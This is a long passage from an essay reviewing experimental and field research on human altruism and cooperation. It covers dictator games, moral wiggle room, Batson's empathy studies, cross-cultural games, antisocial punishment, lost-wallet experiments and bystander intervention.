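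Nicholas Bardsley and, later, Cappelen and colleagues also ran taking games. Engel had reported that the option to take had no statistically significant effect. Zhang and Ortmann disagreed with Engel about how to code such games, and they found a drop in giving that, according to FORRT, was large enough to matter economically.

Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes ran two experiments in which dictators decided how to divide $10, and then learned that they could leave with $9 instead. If they left, the recipient would get nothing and never hear about the game. In the two experiments, 28% and 43% of dictators left. A purely selfish person would have stayed and kept all $10, while someone who cared about the recipient's payoff could have stayed, kept $9 and given the recipient $1. Those who left gave up $1 to avoid disappointing someone or looking mean, which may be considerate but didn't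 benefit the recipient.

Dictators may also care what the experimenter thinks. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues hid dictators' choices from the experimenter as well as from the recipient, giving fell sharply, though some still gave. Dictators were even more selfish when Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner used a survey technique in which chance determines some of the answers, so that nobody can tell from an answer what a particular person chose.

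### Looking away

People also sometimes avoid learning the consequences of their choices. Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang had dictators choose between $5 and $6 for themselves. One choice gave the recipient $5 and the other gave $1, but dictators did not know which was which. They could find out for free, and the recipient would never know whether they had looked. About half chose not to look and took the $6.

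If the $6 option is the harmful one, it gains the dictator one dollar and costs the recipient four. Anyone with a β above 1/5 should then give it up, and so has a reason to look at the recipient's payoff. The average β in experiments is about 0.34, which implies that many more people should look than do. Dana and his co-authors called the scope for using ignorance as an excuse "moral wiggle room".

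Later experiments have confirmed the finding. *Ignorance by Choice* (Linh Vu and colleagues, 2023) pooled games of this kind with 6,531 participants. When people could avoid the information, 40% did, and the share of altruistic choices was 15.6 percentage points lower than when everyone received it.

Caviola and Faulmüller conclude that people mostly pursue their own interests as long as they can seem fair to others and to themselves. The psychologist Daniel Batson calls this moral hypocrisy. In his experiments, people assigned a pleasant task and a dull one to themselves and another participant. Many tossed a coin to be fair, but then gave themselves the pleasant task far more often than chance would explain. They behaved more fairly when they had to face a mirror.

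This account is convincing for some people but goes too far if applied to most. More than half of the dictators did not take the quiet exit, and 60% of the people in Vu's meta-analysis did not avoid the information. Some of them may have had other selfish reasons, such as curiosity, but the experiments give no grounds for assuming that they all did.

If a dictator's ultimate desire is to feel like a decent person, the motive is egoistic even when it leads to a generous gift. Such a dictator could be content with a false belief in their own decency, and looking up the recipient's payoff would put that belief at risk. Someone who wants to actually be decent has to look. An ordinary dictator game can't distinguish these two people, because both of them give.

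Even the people who avoid the information are not simply selfish. Someone with no concern for the recipient or for fairness would have no reason to avoid it and could take the six dollars knowing how that would affect the recipient. People who avoid it have presumably accepted that harming the recipient would be wrong, and don't want to know that they are doing it.

Self-image could restrain a ruler with decisive control even after other people's opinions no longer do. But it works only when the harm is hard to ignore, and a ruler can avoid hearing about harm by choosing who reports to them.

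### Empathy with an easy way out

The recipient in an economic game is usually an anonymous person at another computer, so it is hard to feel much for them. Despite his work on hypocrisy, Batson is the best-known defender of the view that empathy for a particular person can produce a genuinely altruistic motive.

In an experiment published in 1981, he and his colleagues had participants watch a woman called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks. (She was acting.) When Elaine showed distress, the experimenter asked whether the participant would take her place. To vary empathy, the researchers told some participants that Elaine's values and interests were like their own, and told others that they were not. They also varied how easy it was to escape. Some participants could leave after two of the ten rounds of shocks if they refused to help, while others would have to watch all ten. These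 are the percentages who offered to take Elaine's place:

| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| **Elaine unlike the participant** | 18 | 64 |
| **Elaine like the participant** | 91 | 82 |

Most participants who thought Elaine was unlike them left when they could, as people would if they only wanted to end their own discomfort. Nearly all of those who thought she was like them stayed and helped, so empathy apparently did more than increase their discomfort.

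Each of the four groups had only 11 people, so the exact percentages mean little. Also, when Batson's team later told participants that the shocks were clearly painful, even those with high empathy tended to leave if they could. Fear of pain may have outweighed an altruistic motive, but that would still suggest that such motives may not be reliable when helping is painful.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed another egoistic explanation in 1987. They argued that people who feel for a victim also feel sad, and help to cheer themselves up. Leaving the room would not relieve the sadness, which would explain why Batson's participants stayed. Cialdini's team gave people a placebo and told some of them that it would freeze their mood for a while, so helping could not improve it. Bae and colleagues recount that these participants helped significantly less despite their high empathy.

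Batson's team replied with experiments in which participants expected something else, such as a pleasant film, to lift their mood soon. Those with high empathy helped about as readily as before, whereas they should have helped less if their only aim was to feel better.

In the 1990s Cialdini suggested instead that empathy blurs the boundary between self and other, so that helping the victim feels partly like helping oneself. Batson disputed the evidence for this. Such a motive may also not be egoistic, because anyone who offers to take Elaine's shocks must still know that Elaine is a different person.

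Doris and colleagues think Batson's programme has made real progress, but they do not think it has settled the matter. Egoists can still propose other hidden rewards, though each new proposal has to fit more results. The evidence for ultimate concern is fairly good when someone is watching a particular person suffer, but much weaker when the other person is an anonymous stranger with less money.

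### What people say about their motives

A simpler approach is to ask people what they want. Bae and colleagues did this, mostly by reanalysing existing surveys. In 22 samples, mostly of Americans, participants cared 0.52 standard deviations more about having a good effect on future people than about being remembered. In World Values Survey data from 78 countries, concern for others and for nature outscored personal success and pleasure by 0.78.

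The World Values Survey measure is crude. The altruistic side has two statements, one about looking after the environment and one about helping people nearby, and in some countries only the first was available. The egoistic side covers being very successful, being rich and having a good time. A farmer who looks after the land because it feeds him would score as altruistic, and someone who doesn't much want to be rich is not necessarily kind.

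The gap between concern for future people and concern for being remembered was about twice as large among the exceptional altruists whom Bae and colleagues cite in defence of their measures. The gap was 1.08 among people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 1.15 among effective altruists, who give a sizeable part of their income to charities they consider effective. So the questions seem to rank people sensibly, even if everyone's answers are somewhat inflated.

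Self-reports are also very different when people are asked about a particular decision. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked 568 of their participants what had motivated them while playing with humans, 54% said making as much money as possible for themselves, and 6% said making more than other people. Another 28% said they wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% wanted the group to earn as much as possible, even at their own expense.

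People seldom admit to selfishness to look good, so these answers are hard to dismiss. But participants were playing for half a Swiss franc a round, and they may have felt free to pursue money, as kind people do when they play cards. Their goals in the game are therefore weak evidence of what they want in the rest of their lives.

Self-reports are useful evidence of which values people approve of and how they see themselves. They are poor evidence of ultimate desires, which people may not know, and of what people will do when helping requires a sacrifice. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that altruistic inclinations do not always lead to prosocial behaviour. A person could sincerely rate helping others above getting rich and still prefer not to find out whether gaining an extra dollar will cost a stranger four dollars.

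## How much does prosociality differ between societies?

Most of the experiments described so far used students, Europeans or Americans, a small and unusual part of humanity. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich took the ultimatum game to the Machiguenga, who farm small clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% of the money on average. More than three-quarters of the offers were below 30%, but responders rejected only one. When Henrich ran the same game with students in Los Angeles, they offered an average of 48%.

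To find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception, a team of anthropologists and economists ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers, for stakes worth at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to 58% (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005, *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*). In industrialised countries the average is usually between 40% and 50%.

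Responders differed too. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, rejected 24% of offers, while the Aché of Paraguay accepted all 51 they received. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often rejected offers of more than half. In their villages, a person who accepts a large gift owes the giver, who may later demand repayment in an unwelcome form.

Other results also resembled daily life. In Lamalera, Indonesia, where whale hunters divide each catch by precise rules, most proposers offered half and most of the others offered more. The Hadza offered 33% on average. They share meat but complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak it into camp. When Orma herders in East Africa played a public goods game, they named it after the *harambee*, a community collection for a road or school, and contributed 58%. If players apply the rules of whatever familiar situation a game reminds them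 of, the results partly measure local customs, and a different game might have reminded them of a different custom.

No society in the study as a whole behaved as the selfish model predicts, but in about half of them the responders did, accepting nearly every offer. Proposers usually offered more than would have earned them the most, given how often people in their society rejected offers. Henrich and colleagues point out that very cautious proposers, who assumed the worst about rejections, might have made similar offers. The dictator game rules out this explanation because recipients can't reject offers, but only three of the societies played it. Average gifts in those three were between 20% and 32% of the stake, and few people gave nothing.

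### Do markets make people fairer?

Before analysing the data, the team ranked the societies on how far people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with non-relatives. They also ranked them on "market integration", a combination of how much people traded, how large their settlements were and how complex their politics was. Together the two rankings account for 47% of the variation in average offers. The fitted equation, in percentage points, is

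average offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × cooperation rank + 1.2 × market rank

Lamalera ranks 7 on cooperation and 9 on markets, so the equation predicts an offer of 52%. The Machiguenga rank 1 on cooperation and 4.5 on markets, so it predicts 34%. Both predictions are in the right direction, but the actual offers were more extreme.

The finding became well known because it suggests that trading with strangers teaches people to treat them fairly. However, the evidence is thin. The researchers produced the rankings by lining up in a room and swapping places until nobody thought they should move. Trade correlated so strongly with anonymity and political complexity (above 0.9 for each) that the data can't separate its effect from theirs. Some averages came from as few as ten pairs of players. Henrich and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether markets make people fairer or fair-minded people find it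 easier to build markets.

The link mostly disappears within societies. In six of the societies where the team checked, people who worked for wages made no higher offers than their neighbours, though among the Orma they did. Among the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon, a person's village predicted their offer, but the village's distance from the market town did not. This counts against one possible explanation, that markets change the customs of whole communities, including members who rarely trade. In Ecuador, Achuar people offered 43% and Quichua people 25%, even though they lived in the same community and often intermarried.

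A single figure for a society can also be misleading. The Tsimane' gave 32% in the original dictator game. About 15 years later, 109 Tsimane' divided ten coins, packs of cookies or fish hooks and gave 5.9% on average (Sorokowski, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, 2017, *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared*). The smaller sums may explain part of the drop, as may the fact that the earlier participants had played several games in a row. Sorokowski and colleagues also suggest that the Tsimane' had become more involved in markets and so depended less on sharing, which is the reverse of Henrich's pattern.

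Differences within a rich country can be just as large. For *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill (2011) ran dictator games in two neighbourhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne, England, that share a national culture and market economy. Residents of the affluent neighbourhood gave close to half the money, while residents of the deprived one gave close to a tenth.

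### Punishing people who cooperate

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, tested whether the option to punish free riders also sustains cooperation outside the United States and Western Europe. They recruited 1,120 students from 16 groups around the world, chosen to be similar in age and social class. In each place, teams of four played the public goods game described earlier. They played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which a player could spend one token to take three from someone else. Nobody learned who had punished them.

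These are the average contributions in some of the cities, in tokens out of 20:

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish nearly tripled contributions in Melbourne but did not raise them in Muscat. All 16 groups of students punished free riders to a fairly similar degree. They differed much more in antisocial punishment, which in this study means paying to reduce the earnings of someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens it was about as harsh as the punishment of free riders. Groups with more antisocial punishment tended to contribute less (rank correlation −0.90).

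Players who expect to lose tokens for being generous have a reason to contribute less, and free riders have less reason to contribute more. Herrmann and colleagues found that in groups with a lot of antisocial punishment, low contributors raised their contributions less after being punished.

The most likely motive is revenge. In most groups, players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They couldn't know who had punished them, but could guess that it was one of the high contributors. Some players may also have wanted to finish ahead of the others, since each token spent on punishment gave the punisher a relative gain of two tokens over the target. Others may have resented people whose generosity made them look bad.

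Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. People who can't rely on courts may learn to take revenge themselves, or a habit of revenge may make it harder to build courts that people trust. A comparison of 16 student groups can't distinguish between these explanations. The economist Herbert Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* notes that China had relatively little antisocial punishment despite scoring poorly on democracy.

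The table also shows that it is hard to rank societies by how cooperative they are. Students in Muscat contributed twice as much as students in Melbourne when participants could not punish each other, but considerably less when they could.

### One experiment in 125 countries

The largest study of differences between countries is much simpler. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) added an experiment to the Gallup World Poll, which interviews representative samples by telephone or in person. The experiment reached 50,339 people in 125 countries, which are home to 92% of the world's adults.

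Interviewers told each participant that they might be paired with a stranger from their own country. The participant could take $100 or $70, converted to sums with similar buying power in each country. If both players took $70, the researchers would donate $400 to fight global warming. If only one took $70, that person gave up $30 and there was no donation, so a selfish player would take the $100 whatever the other did.

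Worldwide, 69% of people chose the $70, and a majority did so in 121 of the 125 countries. The rate ranged from 28% in Egypt to 91–92% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. It averaged 56% in sub-Saharan Africa and 83% in Western Europe. The differences between countries were about four times as large as chance alone would produce.

Few of the choices involved real money. In 11 countries the choice was hypothetical. In the other 114, the researchers drew one country at random and paid a tenth of its participants, so each person had about a 1 in 1,140 chance that the choice would count. The expected cost of giving up $30 was therefore less than three cents. The expected donation shrank by the same factor, so someone who weighed only expected amounts would have chosen as if the payment were certain. But many people probably find it easier to promise a sacrifice when they are unlikely to have to make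 it.

The choice also depends on what people expect of others. Let p be the chance that the other player takes $70, and suppose a participant values the donation as a gain to other people, with weight β. Taking $70 is then worthwhile if 400pβ is greater than 30(1 − β), which means

β > 30/(30 + 400p)

A person with a β of 0.1 should therefore cooperate only if p is above about 68%. Someone with that β and accurate expectations would take the $70 in Sweden, where about nine in ten people cooperate, but the $100 in Egypt. Andre and colleagues found more cooperation in countries where people expected more of it, so some of the gap between countries may come from different expectations rather than different levels of concern for others. Low expectations and low cooperation can also reinforce each other, because people who see little cooperation have good reason to expect little.

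### What goes with cooperation, and what causes it

Countries' cooperation rates correlate with the logarithm of income per person (r = 0.62). A country with a rate 12 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) has, on average, 93% higher income per person. Cooperation is also higher where governments work well and corruption is low.

Cooperation is lower in countries where people historically lived in large, tight networks of kin. Andre and colleagues report a correlation of about −0.53 between cooperation and an index of such networks. The usual explanation is that tight families cooperate mostly among themselves and distrust outsiders. Some researchers add that the medieval Western Church loosened these ties by banning marriage between cousins, and the countries it influenced longest do have higher rates of cooperation today. But cooperation is also lower where infectious disease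 has been common, perhaps because people there had reason to avoid strangers.

These explanations are hard to tell apart because the same countries tend to be rich, well governed, historically Christian and relatively free of tropical disease. When Andre and colleagues controlled for continent, climate, malaria and other features of geography, the income difference associated with 12 extra points of cooperation fell from 93% to 21%. Some other factor that affects both cooperation and income could still explain the remaining difference.

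Causation could also run in either direction. Cooperation may make a country rich by making trade and taxation easier, or wealth may make people more willing to give up $30. Matching the amount's buying power across countries doesn't solve this problem, since the same basket of goods is a much larger share of a poor person's income. People in a country with corrupt officials might also doubt that anyone would really make the donation. The researchers say they do not try to establish causes or rank the explanations by importance.

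One comparison holds part of the environment constant. Among migrants living in the same country, those whose countries of origin were more distant from each other in ancestry differed more in how often they cooperated, though only by 1.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of ancestral distance. This suggests that people keep some habits or beliefs when they move, but migrant groups also differ in income, education and reasons for leaving.

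### Does a climate donation measure cooperation?

Taking the $70 benefits a climate charity and, through it, people far away. It does nothing for the other player, whose payment depends only on their own choice. Someone who would gladly help a stranger might still take the $100 because they doubt the charity works or care more about other causes. Cooperation was higher in countries with stronger norms about protecting the climate, as we would expect if the experiment partly measured concern about the climate.

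However, countries with higher rates also have more blood donors and had higher rates of Covid vaccination, neither of which is related to the climate. But both depend on health services as well as goodwill, so returning a stranger's lost wallet would be a better comparison.

Other games offer a more direct check. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) ran an online prisoner's dilemma with about 18,000 people, where cooperating benefited the other player. Their national results agree only weakly with those of the climate experiment, accounting for about 9% of the variation in them. The climate experiment probably measures some general willingness to cooperate with strangers, but also much that is specific to its task, so its national percentages shouldn't be read as the share of kind people in each country.

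### A meta-analysis that found no differences

In 2022 Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues pooled more than 1,500 studies of cooperation going back to 1958. They found no significant differences between societies and no systematic link between cooperation and culture, according to Andre and colleagues, who disagree with that result. The Spadaro team's estimates for individual countries are unrelated to those from either the climate experiment or the 42-nation prisoner's dilemma.

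The studies in the meta-analysis varied in group size, payment, communication and whether players could punish each other. Suppose researchers in one country mostly used groups of three and researchers in another used groups of ten. To compare the countries, the meta-analysis has to estimate the effect of group size and subtract it, then do the same for every other feature that varied. Errors in these adjustments could hide real differences between countries. About 80% of the samples were Western, which presumably left few studies to average for many other countries.

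Another possible explanation is that 85% of the samples were students, and students from different countries may resemble each other more than their compatriots do. But this can't be the full explanation, because Herrmann and colleagues also used students and found large differences. And when Andre and colleagues recalculated their own results using only young people with at least a secondary education, the results still had no relation to those of the meta-analysis.

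A single standard task has the opposite weakness. If people in one country distrust climate charities, or find a survey interviewer's promise of money implausible, they will look uncooperative in the experiment. Averaging over many different tasks would tend to cancel out such effects. I therefore don't dismiss the null result, but I think it is weaker evidence than the differences that appear when people in many countries face the same choice. Those differences are too large to be chance, though it is still uncertain how much of them would remain with a different task.

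### The people who were supposed to have no kindness

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik of northeastern Uganda in the mid-1960s and described them as "the loveless people". He reported that they abandoned children, and he thought their culture had become so selfish that the government should scatter them across Uganda in small groups. His bestselling book, *The Mountain People* (1972), became an example of how cruel a culture can make people, and Richard Dawkins cited the Ik's "utter selfishness" in *The Selfish Gene*.

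*Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) describes a very different people. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and they share food, beer, clothing and money between households. Many believe that earth spirits bring trouble to anyone who refuses to share. One village took in a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raid the Ik.

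In dictator games played with about a day's wages, 30 Ik adults who received neutral instructions gave away 23% on average. The average across 17 comparable studies in other societies was 35%, and the researchers calculated that a new study could plausibly find anything from 19% to 52%. That range is so wide that the game is a weak test of whether the Ik are less generous than other people, but the results do rule out the idea that they give nothing. Another 30 people gave significantly more after hearing that the recipient was in need and answering questions about the spirits. Neither the information about need nor the questions about the spirits made a clear difference alone.

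Townsend and colleagues accept that Turnbull may have described what he saw accurately. Drought and famine struck during his stay, in 1965 and 1966, and the Ik remember 1966 as particularly severe. The researchers argue that starving people had lost the physical capacity to cooperate and that sharing returned once there was enough to share. Nobody ran experiments with the Ik in the 1960s, so this explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits reports of how people elsewhere behave in famines. If it is right, Ik culture did not cause the lack of sharing, but ordinary kindness can collapse within a few years if conditions are bad enough.

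Even the sharing that Townsend observed is partly prudent. One Ik man explained that if you keep your grain to yourself, it will run out anyway in the hungry season, and then nobody will share with you.

### Passing the knife

People everywhere seem most alike when they help someone they know with something small. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) studied video recordings of more than 350 people cooking, eating and talking at home or in their villages. The participants spoke eight languages, including Lao, Italian, Siwu in Ghana and Cha'palaa in Ecuador. The researchers noted each time someone asked for or visibly needed immediate help, such as getting a knife or reaching a light switch.

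This happened about once every two minutes. In the 950 cases whose outcome the researchers classified, people helped 752 times, refused 90 times and ignored the request 108 times. Relatives were no more likely to help than others. People who helped usually did so without saying anything, while people who refused normally gave a reason.

Speakers of Murrinhpatha, in northern Australia, were the clearest exception. They ignored requests more often than the others did. One of the researchers suggests that ignoring requests is a polite way of coping with constant demands for goods and favours. They still helped most of the time and rarely refused outright.

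The recordings add to the experiments by showing a kind of prosocial behaviour that hardly varies across very different ways of life. But these favours required almost nothing of the helper, and they passed between people who would need each other's help again within minutes. The recordings therefore don't show how people treat strangers, or what they do when helping requires a large sacrifice.

No society in these studies is wholly selfish towards strangers. Everywhere, some people will pay to punish free riders, and some punish cooperators. In the 42-nation study, people favoured their compatriots to a similar degree around the world. Societies differ in how much people give to someone they will never meet, whether they expect that person to cooperate, and how they treat those who cooperate first. So prosocial behaviour is probably universal, but people's generosity towards strangers depends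 a great deal on where they live and, as with the Ik, on whether they have enough to eat.

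## Do people act the same way outside experiments?

Nearly everyone in the studies described so far knew that researchers were recording what they did, and people may behave better when someone is watching. The best-known version of this objection comes from Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* They accept that people have social preferences, but doubt the external validity of the games, meaning the degree to which the results hold outside the experiment. They write a person's utility from an action a as the sum of a moral part and a money part:

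U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here v is the amount of money at stake, n is the strength of the social norm against the action, and s is how closely others are watching. When the most profitable action violates a social norm, people give up more money to avoid it if n or s is high. In a laboratory s is unusually high, so people should look kinder there than elsewhere.

List, who also ran the taking games, compared how experienced sports-card dealers behaved in the laboratory and at a card show. In the laboratory, buyers offered a price and dealers chose what quality to supply. Dealers supplied better quality to buyers who offered more, though the rules didn't require it. List also sent buyers to dealers' tables at a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. There, a higher offer got a buyer a better card only if the buyer could check the quality and might come back.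 Oriana Bandiera and colleagues found a similar pattern on a British fruit farm where fast picking lowered other workers' pay. Workers took this into account only when they could monitor one another.

These are cases of people doing business, though, and a dealer who takes advantage of a careless customer might still go out of his way to return the customer's lost wallet.

### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people would try to return a lost wallet, using 17,303 wallets in 355 cities and 40 countries. Research assistants handed each wallet to an employee at a bank, museum, post office, hotel, police station or similar place, said they had found it in the street, and left in a hurry. Each wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a grocery list and three business cards giving the owner's email address. Some also held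 local money worth $13.45, adjusted for buying power. The researchers waited 100 days to see who would email the owner.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and the drop in the other two was not statistically significant. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team also tested wallets containing $94.15. Across these countries, employees reported 46% of wallets with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with $94.15.

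Neither the public nor economists expected this. A group of 299 people guessed that Americans would report 73% of empty wallets but only 55% of those with $94.15, and a group of 279 leading academic economists guessed 69% and 66%. The actual American figure for empty wallets was 39%, according to Smithsonian magazine's *People Are Surprisingly Honest About Returning Lost Wallets*. Both groups were wrong about the effect of money and greatly overestimated how many employees would write an email to help a stranger.

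The two-weight model's prediction about money is wrong in the same way. As in the dictator game, each dollar the owner gets back is a dollar the employee gives up, so each extra dollar in the wallet changes the value of reporting the wallet by 2β − 1. With the average β from laboratory experiments, this is about −0.33, so the model predicts fewer reports when the wallet contains more money.

Cohn and colleagues therefore add "theft aversion", the unpleasantness of seeing oneself as a thief. In the formula above, people will report wallets with more money more often if each extra dollar adds more than 33 cents' worth of this unpleasantness. People in surveys did say that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. This is the self-image motive again, but here the temptation is obvious and the owner benefits.

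Theft aversion explains only part of this behavior. In the three countries with the larger sum, the researchers also left some wallets with $13.45 but no key. A key is useful to the owner but worthless to anyone else, and employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet that had one. At least some of them apparently cared about sparing the owner trouble.

The evidence gave little support to more selfish explanations. Security cameras, other people in the room and differences between American states' lost-property laws did not meaningfully change the effect of money. Survey respondents did not expect a bigger reward for returning more. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, they got back over 98% of the money, so employees weren't sending emails and keeping the cash.

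Still, the people tested were at work, and looking after lost property is arguably part of a receptionist's job. Someone who finds a wallet on an empty street has no such duty and no witnesses. Theft aversion also gives people a reason not to take others' property, but not a reason to give away their own.

### Does an unanswered email mean a stolen wallet?

China had the lowest rates in the study. Employees there reported 7% of wallets without money and 22% of those with it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China with 496 wallets, but also checked how many they could get back. Few employees emailed the owner, as before, but the researchers recovered about 78% of the wallets. They argued that people in collectivist cultures show honesty by keeping a wallet safe until the owner comes, and reported that recovery rates were higher in more collectivist parts of China.

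The original team replied in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"* that this last result was a statistical error. The Chinese analysis gave each city a single collectivism score and made a separate adjustment for each city. Those adjustments absorb every difference between cities, so the score has nothing left to explain, and the estimate depends on which city the software uses as a baseline. By changing the baseline, the original team got anything from a strongly positive effect to a strongly negative one. They then ran 4,400 versions of the analysis without the city adjustments, and collectivism had no significant effect in any of them.

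They also defended emails as a measure of honesty. The Chinese researchers got a complete wallet back from 88% of the employees who had emailed, but from only 64% of those who had not.

The original team is right about the regression, but I don't think this makes the comparison between countries valid. Counting only emails understates honesty, since an employee who puts a wallet in a drawer and hands it over intact when asked has not stolen it. But counting every recovered wallet overstates honesty, since some employees may have handed it over only because someone came asking.

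Email is also a poor way to reach people in China, where most use the messaging app WeChat. In *Randomized studies in China...*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) left 660 wallets containing no money in Shanghai and Beijing, each with a code that finders could scan to contact the owner through WeChat. Employees reported 59.3% of them. The researchers warn against comparing this directly with the earlier 7%, because the designs differed in other ways. For example, about three-quarters of their wallets came with a message meant to encourage reporting, such as a reminder of civic duty.

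The effect of money is more certain than the ranking of countries because it comes from comparing employees in the same country, who all had to use email. Yang's team also found that employees emailed more often when the wallet contained money. They found the opposite when they counted complete wallets, but this measure is biased against wallets with money because only those wallets can lose cash. In the original team's simulations, the measure produced a false positive 41% of the time instead of the usual 5%.

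Theft aversion may not be the only reason people are more likely to return a wallet with money in it, since cash may also make a lost wallet look genuine. In one of Hung's surveys, Chinese participants were more likely to suspect a scam when a wallet was empty than when it held a lot of money.

### What people do with $10,000

Ryan Dwyer and colleagues describe a test of generosity with large sums in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023). Two wealthy donors gave 200 people $10,000 each, with almost no conditions. The recipients lived in Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, they used more than $6,400 in ways that helped other people, including almost $1,700 given to charities.

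The researchers asked half of the recipients to share their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. They had predicted that publicity would make people more generous, but the two groups spent similar amounts on others. This is some evidence that reputation wasn't the main motive, though the private group still had to tell the researchers what they had bought.

The $6,400 includes purchases for family and friends. A mother's payment of her son's school fees counts, for example, though she would probably have done much the same with her salary. The donations are a better measure of generosity to strangers. They came to about 17% of the gift, which is a smaller share than the average player gives away in a dictator game, but far more money.

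Recruitment could have inflated this figure. The researchers found participants through the social media channels of TED, an organisation that publishes talks. People who follow TED and volunteer for a mysterious experiment are not a random sample of their countries. Recipients had also just benefited from a stranger's generosity, and may have felt they should pass some of it on.

The money was also a windfall that the recipients had not worked for or counted on for rent. Still, $1,700 is a lot to give away, and in Indonesia or Kenya it would cover many months of ordinary living expenses. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are generous only with small sums, but it doesn't show how much they would give from their wages.

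### Avoiding the request

In ordinary life, people can often avoid being asked to give. Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier studied this in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012) by sending fundraisers door to door in the suburbs of Chicago. Some households found a flyer on their doorknob the day before, giving the time of the visit. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When it also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%, mostly in donations of less than $10.

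Many of the small donors therefore seem to have given money to end an awkward conversation. Larger donations fell less, which suggests that those donors wanted to give. A fundraiser who looked only at the money raised could not have told the two groups apart.

In *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman found a similar pattern outside an American supermarket. Before Christmas, bell ringers collecting for the Salvation Army, a Christian charity, stood at one or both main entrances. They either just rang the bell or also said "please give". The spoken request greatly increased giving, but also led many shoppers to go out of their way to use another door.

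A shopper with no sympathy for the poor could just walk past the bell ringer. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that people avoid the request because they know it would make them feel empathy and then give. Like the dictators who preferred not to know what the other player would receive, these shoppers cared about others but were not very keen to help. Their concern was strong enough to make them avoid the bell ringer, but once they had done so, it had little effect on anyone.

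Surveys show how much people give from their own money rather than from a windfall. For its *World Giving Report 2025*, the Charities Aid Foundation, a British charity, surveyed more than 50,000 people in 101 countries. About 64% had given money in the previous year, and the average gift was about 1% of income. People in Africa gave about 1.5% of their income, while people in Europe, which is richer, gave about 0.6%.

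The 17% that Dwyer's recipients donated is many times higher. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a yearly income has to cover food and rent first, and people may also help others with their time or through their taxes. But the gap is a reason not to treat the 28% given in dictator games as the share of their own money that people would give away. Levitt and List cite a particularly clear example from Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier, in which people who had never contributed to certain charities gave them 60% of the money they received in an experiment.

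### Stepping into a fight

People give little of their income to strangers, but they often help when someone nearby is in trouble. For *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town, and Lancaster, England. In 91% of them, at least one bystander did something to help, such as calming the aggressor, pulling people apart, or consoling the victim. Help was no less likely in Cape Town, where violence is much more common, and it was more likely when more bystanders were present.

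This contradicts the popular idea that crowds just stand and watch. But the 91% is the chance that a victim gets help from at least one person, not the chance that any given bystander helps. If 16 people are watching and each has a 14% chance of stepping in, whatever the others do, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.86¹⁶, or about 91%. Victims can therefore be likely to get help even in a society where six out of seven bystanders do nothing.

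The footage is valuable because nobody in it was acting for an experimenter. It doesn't show what people do unobserved, though, since a public conflict has an audience. Some of the bystanders may also have been friends of the people fighting.

### Do games predict what a person will do?

The evidence so far concerns how people behave on average, not whether those who are generous in games are also generous elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, invited 363 people to a London laboratory on three days of one week. On the second day, the participants played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On the third, they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and encountered one of five situations as they left.

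In one situation, a man asked for help carrying two large boxes downstairs, and 88% of people helped. In another, he asked to borrow a phone, and 70% lent theirs. When a collector asked for money, 58% gave to a children's charity, 50% to the laboratory's research fund and 33% to an environmental charity.

The researchers compared eight decisions from the games with each of these situations, and with the three requests for money combined. Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, though chance alone would produce about two. Decisions in the games were also only weakly related to how often people said they had helped others, with no correlation above 0.2.

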